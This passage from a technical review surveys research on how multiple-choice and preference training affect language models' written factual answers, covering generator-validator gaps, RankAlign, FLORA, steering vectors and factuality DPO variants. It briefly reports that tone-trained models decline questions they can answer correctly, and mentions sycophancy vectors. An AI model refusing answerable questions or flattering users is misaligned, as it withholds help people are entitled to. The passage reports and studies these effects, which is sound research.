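The result weakened further when Wu and colleagues subtracted the score that each reply received after a neutral prompt, which removes any general tendency to produce that reply. In Llama-3.1-8B, the shift fell from about 22 points to 6.1, and it no longer favoured the trained belief over the others. The model had mostly become more likely to give certain replies whatever the situation. Similarly, a model trained on facts might answer "Canberra" to many questions about cities. Its score on the Australian item would rise even though it had learned little geography.

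On established questionnaires that ask for ratings, the trained models' answers moved in a positive or negative direction, but the specific effects of beliefs about worth, connection and competence disappeared. These questionnaires are further from the training format than the inventory is.

The size of the shift also depended on how the text was presented in training. In Llama-3.1-8B, the shift was 22.0 points when the sentences were the model's own replies, 16.5 when they were another person's thoughts, and 11.2 when they were examples on a worksheet. A trainer who wants a model to state a fact should therefore probably put it in the model's own answer, not just in a document it learns to reproduce. This advice rests on an analogy, though, and reactions to events such as a late bus are very different from facts such as the name of a capital city.

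The training also affected answers to factual questions. Models trained on the "incapable" replies chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as those trained on the "capable" ones, even on questions that both answered correctly without that option. The tone of a text target can therefore make a model decline questions it can answer correctly. Tests of free answers should count refusals separately from wrong answers, because a refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the fact.

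### Free answers after DPO or listwise training

None of these experiments applies DPO or a listwise loss to multiple-choice items. Few studies appear to have trained a model this way and then tested its free answers, and related studies each lack part of that design. *LookAlike* applied DPO to answer options and had the model write freely, but it wrote new distractors instead of answers. Sood and Savelka compared a softmax over candidate answers with ordinary SFT, but scored only the candidates. Tang and Feng judged free responses after listwise training, but trained on chatbot answers instead of exam items.

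The results for SFT on letters don't reliably predict how preference losses would perform with text targets. Training on a pair such as "Canberra" over "Sydney", with no options in the prompt, changes the same probabilities the model uses to answer freely. This removes the mismatch that probably limited Liu and colleagues' model. But likelihood displacement could still make "Canberra" less likely, which is not a risk with cross-entropy on the same answer. Preference training could therefore give better free answers than letter training but worse ones than SFT on the text of the correct answer.

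An experiment with invented facts could settle much of this. A researcher could write several hundred questions about an imaginary country, each with four plausible answers, and choose the correct one at random. Using half of the questions, one copy of a model would train to produce the letter of the correct answer, another would train to produce its text, and others would train with DPO or a listwise loss. Every copy would then answer all the questions, reworded and without options.

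Because the keys are random, the model can't have learned them beforehand or infer them from the style of the options. If it gives the key more often for the trained questions than for the others, the trained facts themselves have carried over to free answers. The same test on real questions that the model only sometimes answers correctly would show whether the losses also work for facts it has already partly learned.

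## Measured gaps between choosing an answer and producing it

A model that picks the right option but writes a wrong answer has a generator–validator gap. Researchers can measure this gap directly because it exists even in models that never had multiple-choice training. The measurements show how much a model's choices already differ from its written answers, but not whether training it to choose better would change what it writes.

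### Choosing and writing in existing models

One of the largest recent gaps comes from personal advice, not facts. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests whether models can identify when to apply something they remember about a user. In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market counter. The user can afford hand-poured coffee in the first version, but has only enough credit for the self-serve urn in the second. The memory and the request stay the same, but the remembered preference should guide the answer only in the first version. The benchmark has 1,227 such pairs.

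In the selection test, a model picks one of four replies. In the generation test, it writes its own reply, which another language model grades. The situations come in pairs, and a model succeeds on a pair only if it handles both correctly. Eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, succeeded on 23.6% to 66.4% of pairs when selecting and 3.6% to 18.3% when writing. Random guessing would succeed on 12.5% of pairs in the selection test.

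Lu and colleagues caution that the two ranges are not directly comparable because selection requires only a choice, while a written answer must pass separate checks for using the preference and for suiting the situation. The scoring also excludes written answers that hedge between two recommendations.

Lu and colleagues provide better evidence with a matched comparison, limited to pairs on which a model had selected correctly in both situations. When the same model wrote its own answers to those pairs, it used the preference both times in 71.8% to 92.2% of cases. In the coffee example, Claude Opus 5 selected the reply that recommended the urn coffee, but its own answer told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later.

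Listing the options may help by making it clear that the answer need not follow the remembered preference. A stricter prompt that explained this raised GPT-6 Astra's success rate on written answers from 17.9% to 26.8%, so part of the gap seems to come from how the model interprets the task. The gap is probably smaller for factual questions, such as one about Australia's capital, because no remembered preference pulls the written answer in the wrong direction.

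Other tasks show almost no gap. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave models problems such as scheduling a meeting or choosing an apartment for a group. The model had to propose a solution, ask for missing information, or, if the request was impossible, suggest the smallest change that would make it possible. The models answered the same 1,080 problems in two formats, writing a full answer in one and picking from four options in the other, where exactly one option was fully correct. Software checked every answer.

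| Model | Fully correct when writing | Fully correct when selecting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.6% | 97.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.6% | 96.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.5% | 83.2% |

Claude did worse with options, and it asked unnecessary questions or proposed unnecessary changes nearly twice as often. A wrong option can evidently mislead a model that would have found the right answer on its own. The small gaps also make sense because each problem contains everything needed to solve it. A model can work out a meeting time with or without options, whereas it has to recall the name of a capital.

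The same experiments show that a test can easily create a gap. With the original prompts, on a larger set of problems, GPT-6 Astra chose the right type of response 92.6% of the time but gave a fully acceptable answer only 50.8% of the time. When the prompt spelled out what the answer had to contain, it gave a fully acceptable answer 94.4% of the time. Li and colleagues traced much of the original shortfall to impossible requests, where the model correctly proposed a change but left out the resulting solution or put it in a place that wasn't checked. A tester who finds a large gap between chosen and written answers should first check whether the prompt made the grading requirements clear.

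Models can even do better when they write their own answers than when they choose from options. Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, gave six models the same questions in both formats and let them revise their answers up to five times. With options, the models did better on questions about what a pronoun refers to but worse on a subset of TruthfulQA. TruthfulQA's options may lead a model to a misconception it would otherwise avoid.

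### How RankAlign measures the gap

Most of these tests count correct answers. A finer measure compares how likely a model is to write each possible answer with how strongly it endorses that answer. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, compute both as log-odds. The generator score of an answer is

$$l_G = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(A \mid x_G)}{1-\pi_\theta(A \mid x_G)}$$

where $x_G$ is a prompt such as "A poodle is a kind of" and $A$ is the first token of the answer. For the validator score, the model reads a question such as "Is it true that a poodle is a mammal?":

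$$l_V = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(\text{Yes} \mid x_V)}{\pi_\theta(\text{No} \mid x_V)}$$

The actual formula adds up several spellings of "Yes" and "No". The model sees one candidate at a time, so this is a true-or-false test, not multiple choice.

Rodriguez and colleagues measure agreement as the correlation between the two scores over all questions and candidate answers. The correlation is 1 if the scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. In one disagreement, Gemma-2-2B rates "fruit" as the most likely continuation of "Olives are a kind of" but answers "No" when asked whether olives are fruit.

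An older measure counts only how often a model endorses its own top answers, so a model that says "Yes" to everything gets a perfect score. On a synonym-finding task, fine-tuning on examples where generator and validator already agreed raised Gemma's score on this measure from 41.5% to 93.4%, while the correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.55.

Correlation also has a weakness: it can be high even when the two scores favor different answers. Suppose that, on the Australian item, the model answers Sydney with probability 0.50, Canberra 0.30, Melbourne 0.15 and Ottawa 0.05. When asked about each city separately, it says "Yes" with probability 0.40 for Sydney, 0.90 for Canberra, 0.10 for Melbourne and 0.01 for Ottawa. The correlation is 0.79, mainly because both scores put Melbourne and Ottawa last, but the model endorses Canberra and answers Sydney most often.

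### Training with RankAlign

RankAlign's main version trains the validator to agree with the generator. It takes two question–answer pairs and finds which answer the generator considers more probable. It then trains the model to be more likely to say "Yes" to that one:

$$L=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\log\pi_\theta(\text{Yes}\mid x_{V,w})-\log\pi_\theta(\text{Yes}\mid x_{V,l})\big]\Big)$$

Here $x_{V,w}$ is the validation question for the answer with the higher generator probability, and $x_{V,l}$ is the question for the other answer. DPO compares two answers to one prompt. RankAlign's formula is similar, but it compares one answer, "Yes", after two different prompts and uses no reference model.

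The reverse version trains the generator to agree with the validator. It replaces "Yes" with the two candidate answers and uses the validator to determine which should be more probable.

The direction of training matters a lot when a trainer cares about particular facts. In the example, the validator is right and the generator is wrong, so training the validator to match the generator would push the model towards endorsing Sydney. The main version skips pairs whose probabilities differ by less than a factor of about 12, which would exclude this pair, but it would use one where the model strongly favoured a wrong answer. The reverse version would make Canberra more likely and Sydney less likely, which is what the trainer wants.

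Rodriguez and colleagues tested three models with 2 or 3 billion parameters on four tasks: naming an item's category, replacing a word with a synonym (SWORDS), predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA), and answering trivia questions (TriviaQA). The main version raised the correlation by an average of 31.8 points, where 100 is perfect. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-2B.

| Task | Correlation: untrained | RankAlign | Reverse version | Generator accuracy: untrained | RankAlign | Reverse version |
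|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | 76.4 | 94.2 | 87.1 | 83.7% | 83.8% | 90.2% |
| SWORDS | 58.4 | 76.6 | 47.1 | 77.7% | 51.1% | 79.3% |
| LAMBADA | 6.1 | 60.0 | 11.3 | 99.3% | 94.8% | 98.5% |
| TriviaQA | 19.4 | 56.8 | 29.9 | 88.6% | 44.5% | 71.6% |

The accuracy columns show how often the generator's acceptance or rejection of an answer matches the correct label. The generator counts as accepting an answer if the answer's first token is among the model's 100 most likely tokens, so these columns don't measure answers that the model wrote. LAMBADA and TriviaQA contain only correct answers, so their correlations don't cover wrong ones.

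On SWORDS, the main version reduced the generator's performance to chance. After training, most synonyms, both correct and incorrect, had dropped out of the top 100, so the generator rejected nearly all of them. The loss applies only to the word "Yes", but the same weights also produce the answers, and no term in the loss keeps those answers probable.

Training can also make the validator worse. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B answered "Yes" to every correct TriviaQA answer in the test. Afterwards it answered "Yes" to only 5% of them, although the correlation had risen from 13 to 70. The loss compares two probabilities of "Yes" without fixing the value of either, so both can fall, much as both responses can become less likely under DPO. A higher correlation can so come with worse answers in both formats.

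Adding a reference model to the loss sometimes helps. It raised Gemma's generator accuracy on TriviaQA from 44.5% to 86.0%, and the correlation was also higher, at 67.5. Rodriguez and colleagues describe the overall effect as neutral to negative, and on SWORDS the reference model did not restore the generator's performance. But trivia is the task closest to teaching facts, so Gemma's result is a good reason to try a reference model.

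The reverse version improved the correlation less, but it improved the generator on the category task by 6.5 points for Gemma and 6.1 for Llama-3.2-3B. This is some evidence that a model's judgments about listed answers can improve the answers it is likely to produce. On trivia, however, Gemma's accuracy fell by 17 points. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the validator's probabilities may be less well calibrated, which would make them a poor guide for the generator.

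Ordinary SFT did better on trivia than either version of RankAlign. Rodriguez and colleagues trained Gemma on the correct answers and on the word "Yes" for each of them, and generator accuracy rose slightly, to 90.5%. The correct answer's mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1/rank, which is 1 if the correct answer is always the most likely) rose from 0.53 to 0.59. It fell to 0.10 with RankAlign and to 0.17 with the reverse version. When an answer key is available, training on it is a simpler and safer way to improve written answers than training the model to be self-consistent.

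### Correct answers that are rarely said

Perfect correlation may not be the right goal. Suppose a question asks for the name of the emergency in which the heart's blood supply is cut off. A good validator should score "myocardial infarction" as highly as "heart attack", since both are correct. But a generator's probabilities must sum to one across all possible answers, so "myocardial infarction" gets a lower score because people use the phrase less often.

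The same problem arises when a question has several different answers. Helium and oganesson are both noble gases, but a model asked for an example would probably give helium more often.

Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, derive a correction from an idealized model that never says anything it believes to be wrong. The model is uncertain about which answers are correct. Let $v$ be one possibility, a complete list of the correct answers, and let $p(v\mid x)$ be the model's confidence in it. The validator's probability for an answer $y$ is the total confidence in the lists that contain $y$:

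$$p_V(y\mid x)=\sum_{v\,\ni\, y}p(v\mid x)$$

The generator also has to choose among the correct answers. If it believes list $v$, it says $y$ with probability $\pi(y\mid v,x)$, so

$$p_G(y\mid x)=\sum_{v\,\ni\, y}p(v\mid x)\,\pi(y\mid v,x)$$

Now suppose someone asks the same model for an incorrect answer. It says $y$ only if it believes a list without $y$, which gives a third probability:

$$p_{G'}(y\mid x)=\sum_{v\,\not\ni\, y}p(v\mid x)\,\pi'(y\mid v,x)$$

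Dividing $p_G$ by $p_V$ gives the average chance of saying $y$ when it is correct. Dividing $p_{G'}$ by $1-p_V$ gives the average chance of offering $y$ as a wrong answer when it is incorrect. Rearranging the two results gives

$$\frac{p_V}{1-p_V}=\frac{p_G}{p_{G'}}\cdot r$$

where $r$ is the second average divided by the first. If a common phrase is equally common in both roles, $r$ is 1. The validator's log-odds then equal a corrected generator score:

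$$s(y\mid x)=\log p_G(y\mid x)-\log p_{G'}(y\mid x)$$

Suppose a model produces "heart attack" with a probability of 0.60 when asked for the correct answer and 0.006 when asked for a wrong one. For "myocardial infarction", the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.0002. The first phrase is 30 times as likely as the second, but each is 100 times as likely when the model is asked for the correct answer as when it is asked for a wrong one, so both get a corrected score of 4.6.

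Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that they can't easily check whether $r$ is close to 1. The assumption looks weakest for simple exam questions. If a question has one correct answer with only one wording, the idealized model gives that answer whenever it believes it, however rare the name is. Then $p_G$ already equals $p_V$, and a correction for frequency could introduce an error. The correction is more useful when a fact has several wordings, such as "Canberra" and "the city of Canberra", or when a question has several correct answers.

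### Training with FLORA

The training method based on this correction is Frequency-corrected Learning of Ordered Rank Alignment (FLORA). It trains the generator to agree with the validator, like RankAlign's reverse version, but it compares only answers to the same prompt. The loss is

$$L=-\log\sigma\big(s(y^{+}\mid x)-s(y^{-}\mid x)\big)+\lambda_G L_{\mathrm{answer}}+\lambda_V L_{\mathrm{verdict}}$$

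where $y^{+}$ is the answer that the validator prefers and $y^{-}$ the other one. $L_{\mathrm{answer}}$ is ordinary cross-entropy on answers with a correct label, and $L_{\mathrm{verdict}}$ is cross-entropy on the right "Yes" or "No". FLORA also drops pairs in which the validator's preference contradicts a known label, so a trainer with an answer key would not reinforce the model's mistakes on those items.

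There are two ways to compute the correction. One is to prompt the model for an incorrect answer and measure the probability of $y$. The other is to measure the probability of $y$ with no question before it. The preference term then looks like DPO with $\beta$ set to 1, except that DPO subtracts the log-probability under a frozen model given the question.

Correcting the score helps even without training. On questions asking for an example of a category, Rodriguez and colleagues measured how often a correct answer scored above an incorrect one, where guessing gives 50%. For the untrained Gemma-2-9B, the rate rose from 66.9% with the raw score to 81.2% with the wrong-answer correction. Some of the apparent gap therefore comes from some answers being more common than others. The effect on correlation is less consistent. On programming problems, the no-question correction improved the ranking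 of answers but lowered the correlation from 34.1 to 22.4.

Rodriguez and colleagues then trained models on category questions, programming problems from HumanEval, and IFEval, a set of writing tasks with explicit instructions such as "at least 350 words". The table shows how often each model ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one, using whichever correction worked best on each task at test time.

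| Task and model | Untrained | SFT | RankAlign | FLORA, no-question correction | FLORA, wrong-answer correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, Gemma-2-9B | 78.2% | 74.4% | 74.9% | 85.1% | 60.8% |
| IFEval, Qwen-3.5-9B | 69.3% | 73.1% | 75.4% | 79.6% | 66.0% |
| HumanEval, Gemma-4-31B | 72.9% | 84.5% | 86.9% | 92.2% | 94.2% |
| HumanEval, Qwen-3.5-9B | 65.7% | 94.1% | 90.2% | 83.2% | 88.9% |
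| Categories, Gemma-2-9B | 81.2% | 88.1% | 91.6% | 92.5% | 92.3% |
| Categories, Qwen-3.5-9B | 73.5% | 82.6% | 88.2% | 87.3% | 88.2% |

The better FLORA variant beat every other method by up to 7.3 points in four of the six rows and tied in one. Its correlation between generator and validator was up to 27 points higher than the next-best method's (62.8 versus 35.5 for Gemma-2-9B on IFEval). FLORA did not reduce the validator's accuracy, whereas RankAlign made Llama's verdicts on trivia less accurate.

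On IFEval, the wrong-answer correction left both models worse than before training, but on programming with Gemma it was the better of the two corrections. A trainer would need labelled answers from the task to know which correction to use.

Frequency correction seems to account for part of the gain. When Rodriguez and colleagues removed it from training but kept it at test time, the ranking score fell by 6.6 points on IFEval, 6.3 on HumanEval and 1.6 on the category task. The correction mattered least on the category task, which is the closest of the three to recalling facts.

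The programming results need some caution. Rodriguez and colleagues made all the correct solutions unlikely by changing their variable names to uppercase. If the incorrect solutions kept their usual names, as the description suggests, a model could learn to recognize correct programs by their capital letters. That would explain why plain SFT on correct solutions raised Qwen's score from 65.7% to 94.1%, higher than FLORA did.

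None of these figures shows that the models wrote better answers. The tests ranked fixed sets of candidates, most of which the trained model would rarely produce, and Rodriguez and colleagues say the tests don't demonstrate an effect on the most likely answer. The corrected score also differs from the probability that a model writes an answer. "Canberra" could move above "Sydney" on the corrected score while "Sydney" remained the more likely output because it is the more common word. FLORA is promising evidence that a model's own judgments can improve its ranking of possible answers, but a trainer who wants a model to state a fact would still have to test what the model writes.

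### Steering vectors made from multiple-choice pairs

Steering vectors provide more indirect evidence. Cao and colleagues criticized building them from answer letters. If a vector built from multiple-choice questions captures an option's meaning, it should affect open answers as well as choices.

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, tested whether the vectors capture meanings or letters. They used questions about whether a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. When they built the vectors, A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They then reassigned the letters and applied the same vectors. A vector that captured "expected" should favour whichever letter now meant expected.

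Instead, the vectors mostly kept favouring the original letters. With the original assignment, they shifted the model's preference by 4.63 on a log-probability scale. When A meant expected, B taboo and C normal, the shift was 3.00 towards the original letter and −0.33 towards the original meaning. The shift towards the original letter was larger under all five reassignments. On a collection of everyday moral judgments, however, the vectors followed the meaning more than the letter.

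Gao and colleagues also applied published vectors for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) to two Llama 2 models and graded 918 open-ended answers. They report that multiple-choice and open-ended tests can lead to different conclusions about what a vector does.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, reached a similar result with newer models and more behaviours. Across seven behaviours and four models, a vector's effect on one set of multiple-choice questions predicted its effect on new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.945. Vectors built from shuffled labels did much worse, so the original vectors had captured something specific to each behaviour. But the effects carried over unevenly to open answers, so even a highly reliable multiple-choice result can be a poor guide to what the model writes.

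Steering is only loosely analogous to training. Steering adds a fixed vector to a model's activations, whereas supervised training changes the weights over many steps to fit the targets. Most of the behaviours studied are also general tendencies, such as agreeing with the user, rather than individual facts. We therefore can't use these studies to predict how often a model trained on multiple choice will write "Canberra".

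These results add a reason to shuffle the options when training on letters, because a model can use a fixed link between letters and meanings as a shortcut. A tester who wants to know whether the model has learned a fact should also change the letters and ask the question without any options, since a model can succeed on the original format after learning little more than which letter to favour.

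## Factual accuracy after preference training on written answers

A trainer can avoid the mismatch between choosing an answer and writing one by building preference pairs from written answers. Both responses are then the kind of text a user would read, often a whole paragraph. Labelling the pairs becomes the hard part. An exam question comes with an answer key, but two paragraphs about the same person may each contain a dozen claims, some true and some false, and someone has to decide which paragraph is more accurate.

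### From claims to preference pairs

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality*, automated that decision, because human fact-checking costs about $2,000 for 505 short biographies. Their method has four steps:

1. A model writes several answers to each prompt, such as a request for a one-paragraph biography of Mary Wollstonecraft.
2. GPT-3.5 splits each answer into atomic claims, which are short statements of one fact each.
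3. A scorer estimates how likely each claim is to be true, and the answer's score is the average over its claims.
4. Every two answers to the same prompt form a pair, with the higher-scoring answer as the chosen response. Ties drop out.

Ten biographies of one person give up to 45 pairs, so the 288 people in the training set give up to 12,960 pairs. Training starts with SFT on all the answers, followed by DPO on the pairs.

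Tian and colleagues tried two ways of scoring factual accuracy. The first, FActScore, uses a small language model to check each claim against Wikipedia. The second needs no reference text. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as "When was Yo-Yo Ma born?", and Llama-1-7B answers it 20 times. If 70% of the answers are 1955 and 30% are 1953, the claim scores 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. A variant uses the largest share as the score, which here is 0.7.

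The confidence score depends only on the question, not on the answer the passage gives. If the model answers Sydney 90% of the time and Canberra 10%, a claim about Australia's capital scores 0.82 whichever city it names. This version teaches the model to write about things it answers consistently. That may help with a biography, where the writer chooses what to include, but it does little for a user who asks one particular question.

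The table shows the average number of claims per answer for Llama-2-7B. The chat version is Meta's own model, trained with RLHF.

| Llama-2-7B | Biographies: correct | Wrong | Share correct | Medical answers: correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 13.5 | 6.5 | 68.7% | 10.7 | 6.2 | 62.7% |
| Chat version | 21.4 | 6.3 | 77.4% | 9.6 | 6.7 | 61.9% |
| DPO with Wikipedia scores | 19.3 | 2.8 | 88.0% | 13.3 | 3.0 | 80.9% |
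| DPO with confidence scores (largest share) | 11.7 | 3.5 | 78.3% | 12.9 | 5.3 | 70.6% |

Compared with the chat version, DPO with Wikipedia scores cut the share of wrong claims by half in medical answers and by 47% in biographies. The paper's abstract gives 53% for biographies, which does not match its table. Confidence scores also reduced errors, but the biographies lost some correct claims too.

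FActScore both labelled the training pairs and graded the results, so part of the gain could come from the model learning to write answers that FActScore rates highly. Training for accuracy also made the answers less fluent. When GPT-4 compared 100 answers for fluency, it preferred the model trained on Wikipedia scores to the SFT model only 33% of the time.

Accuracy rose less when the model was tested on a different subject from the one it was trained on. After Tian and colleagues gave the chat version further training on biographies, its accuracy on medical questions rose by 1.6 points, compared with 4.8 points after training on medical answers. Training on medical answers raised its accuracy on biographies by 2.2 points, compared with 4.7 points after training on biographies.

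Researchers still use this approach. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) applies DPO to pairs of summaries. But a summary only has to agree with the source text in the prompt, so the model doesn't need to recall facts.

### False sentences in the better passage

A whole-passage loss treats every sentence in the chosen response as good and every sentence in the rejected one as bad. Suppose the chosen response is "Canberra is the capital of Australia. It lies on the coast." and the rejected one is "Sydney is the capital of Australia. It has a famous opera house." The first response names the correct capital, but DPO also raises the probability of its false claim about the coast and lowers the probability of the true claim about the opera house.

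Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, fix this by leaving those sentences out of the loss. An annotating model, ANAH-v2, marks each sentence $s_i$ with $a_i=0$ if it is correct and $a_i=1$ if it is not. The loss then uses only the correct sentences of the chosen response and the incorrect ones of the rejected response:

$$M_w=\sum_{i:\,a_i=0}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_i\mid x,s_{<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_i\mid x,s_{<i})},\qquad M_l=\sum_{j:\,a_j=1}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_j\mid x,s_{<j})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_j\mid x,s_{<j})}$$

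$$L=-\log\sigma\big(\beta M_w-\beta M_l\big)$$

In the example, only the two sentences about the capital remain. The masked sentences are still context for later ones, so the model may learn to write a true sentence after a false one. Likelihood displacement can also still occur.

Gu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 8,000 questions and tested it on 177 questions about other topics and on biographies. They scored the answers with FActScore and with ANAH-v2, which gives the share of correct sentences.

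| Training | Test questions, ANAH-v2 | Test questions, FActScore | Biographies, FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 19.4% | 30.3% |
| Tian and colleagues' method | 56.8% | 22.7% | 38.0% |
| DPO on whole passages | 68.4% | 23.4% | not reported |
| Mask-DPO | 77.5% | 25.6% | 39.4% |

The 28-point gain in the first column is probably inflated, because ANAH-v2 both labelled the training data and scored the results. Mask-DPO did not use FActScore for its labels, and FActScore rose by 6.1 points on the test questions and 9.1 on biographies. Masking accounts for 2.1 points of the gain on the test questions, and ordinary DPO accounts for the rest.

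Training also reduced the number of claims per biography, from 31.6 to 15.2 for wrong claims and from 16.8 to 12.2 for correct ones. This raises the percentage of claims that are correct, but a reader who wanted one of the missing facts would be worse off.

Preference pairs made from exam items rarely need masking. An answer such as "Canberra" or "Sydney" makes a single claim, so the loss cannot accidentally reward a false claim inside a preferred answer. That problem would return if a trainer had a model expand each option into a paragraph, which could mix true and false claims.

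### Preference labels that favour the false answer

A worse flaw in general preference data is that the chosen response may be less accurate than the rejected one. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with Australia's capital in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*. An annotator might prefer a confident sentence that names Sydney, "its largest and most iconic city", to the correct but bare answer "Canberra".

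They had GPT-4o-mini label every response in a public preference collection as factual or hallucinated, and they added synthetic false answers. Their method, F-DPO, then makes two changes to DPO. It swaps the two responses if only the rejected one is factual, and it subtracts a constant from the margin when the chosen response is factual and the rejected one is not:

$$L=-\log\sigma\big(\beta(m-\lambda\,\Delta h)\big)$$

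Here $m$ is the difference between the two log-ratios in the DPO loss, $\Delta h$ is 1 for those pairs and 0 for all others, and $\lambda$ is 100.

Chaduvula and colleagues trained seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on 45,000 pairs. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' answers out of 10, and any answer below 5 counted as a hallucination.

| Model | Untrained | DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
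| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Ordinary DPO increased hallucination in five of the seven models, so we shouldn't expect preference training in general to improve accuracy. F-DPO did better than DPO with every model, though it left Gemma-2-2B slightly worse than no training. The size of these gains is uncertain because the same model labelled the data and judged the answers. As an outside check, F-DPO raised Qwen2.5-14B's score on TruthfulQA's single-answer multiple-choice test from 50.0% to 58.5%, which suggests that training on written answers can also improve choices between listed ones.

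Multiple-choice data does not need the swap, because the answer key already marks the correct answer as preferred. The margin would still apply to every exam item, which looks risky. If $\beta$ is 0.1, a pair starts with a weight of 0.99995 instead of DPO's usual 0.5, and the weight falls to 0.5 only when $m$ reaches 100. For a short pair such as Canberra and Sydney, that means multiplying the ratio of their probabilities by about $10^{43}$. The margin would keep the weight from falling too early, but it could cause squeezing by pushing Sydney down long after its probability had become negligible. A much smaller $\lambda$ would make more sense for short answers.

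### Questions unlike the training data

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Under-Alignment*, tested whether preference training on biographies also makes a model more accurate about other things. They trained two Llama models, each on about 2,750 pairs of biographies labelled with FActScore, using five preference losses, including DPO and IPO. They then tested the models on new biographies, open requests for information, questions with a false premise, and questions with short factual answers. One false-premise question asks why Einstein won the 1922 Nobel Prize in Physics, when his prize was for 1921.

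They also tried adding two other kinds of preference pair to the biographies. For their own method, Atomic Preference Enhanced Factuality Tuning (APEFT), they extracted single claims from the biographies and repeatedly asked the model whether each was true. When the model was right only some of the time, they used a correct verdict as the chosen response and an incorrect one as the rejected response. For comparison, they paired the model's contradictory answers to trivia questions about the same famous people, using questions it sometimes got right. The table shows the results with DPO.

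| Model and training pairs | Biographies | Open requests | False premises | Short facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, none | 82.1% | 60.4% | 23.0% | 68.1% |
| Biographies | 87.4% | 62.4% | 36.2% | 65.1% |
| Biographies and verdicts (APEFT) | 88.1% | 63.7% | 39.0% | 69.6% |
| Biographies and trivia | 87.5% | 64.7% | 29.2% | 71.6% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, none | 86.4% | 69.1% | 82.9% | 74.3% |
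| Biographies | 91.9% | 72.3% | 56.0% | 70.2% |
| Biographies and verdicts (APEFT) | 90.7% | 69.5% | 67.3% | 77.3% |
| Biographies and trivia | 91.8% | 71.7% | 50.2% | 77.9% |

Training on biography pairs improved the biographies the models wrote but made both models worse at short facts. Llama 2's accuracy on short facts fell further as the number of pairs grew.

Yuan and colleagues report that APEFT improves performance by an average of 3.45%. Their table shows about that gain over the untrained models, but most of it comes from Llama 2, which gained an average of 5.8 points across the five losses. Llama 3 gained an average of 1.0 point, and with DPO it scored two points below its untrained average.

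The trivia pairs are the data in these experiments most like pairs made from an exam item. Each has a factual question, a right answer and a wrong one, with no options in the prompt. Adding them raised accuracy on short facts 2.2 to 8.2 points above the untrained model's, for both models and under all five losses. This is encouraging evidence that preference training on short answers improves a model's short answers to other questions. However, the wrong answers were the model's own mistakes, and the questions covered only facts it partly knew, so distractors written for an exam and unfamiliar facts could give different results.

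Training on the same pairs lowered Llama 3's accuracy on questions with false premises to below the untrained level under all five losses. With DPO, it fell by almost 33 points. Part of that drop comes from the biographies, which had already lowered accuracy by 27 points. The drop may occur because every chosen response is a specific answer, so the model is never trained to reject a question. A trainer who uses exam items could add some unanswerable questions, with a correction as the preferred answer.

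Yuan and colleagues attribute the poor results on other datasets to under-alignment, meaning that training barely changed the model's answers. To measure this, they gave the untrained model each of the trained Llama 2's responses up to a given token and checked whether it would have ranked that token lower. Such shifts were about a third as common on open requests as on biographies. Under-alignment explains the small gains on open requests, but not Llama 3's 27-point loss on false premises, where training must have changed the answers a good deal for the worse.

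### Bringing out facts the model already knows

All of these tests use new questions, so the improvements cannot come from memorizing the training answers. Either the model became better at stating facts it had already learned, or it began to leave out low-confidence claims.

The clearest evidence on factual accuracy after preference training comes from *FLAME*, in which Lin, Gao and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to write biographies using answers from different sources. Some answers came from the pretrained model alone. Others came from the same model with retrieved documents in its prompt, which raised its FActScore from 39.1% to 55.4%.

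| Training | FActScore | Correct claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (examples in the prompt) | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| SFT on the model's own answers | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on answers written with documents | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, own better answer over own worse | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, answer written with documents over own answer | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

Training on written answers made the model less accurate, and DPO lowered accuracy much more than SFT did. Gu and colleagues found the same with a newer model. When the chosen responses came from Llama 3.1 with a reference document in its prompt, accuracy as measured by ANAH-v2 fell to 39.4%, ten points lower than before preference training.

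Lin and colleagues blame the unfamiliar information in answers written with documents. Gu and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the different prompts used to produce the chosen and rejected responses. The two explanations are compatible. A document lets the writer add specific details, so detail is an easy way to tell the chosen responses from the rejected ones. A model that learns to add detail but has no document to draw on has to make the details up. Gu and colleagues' model wrote 2,224 sentences on the test questions after training, up from 937 before, which fits this explanation.

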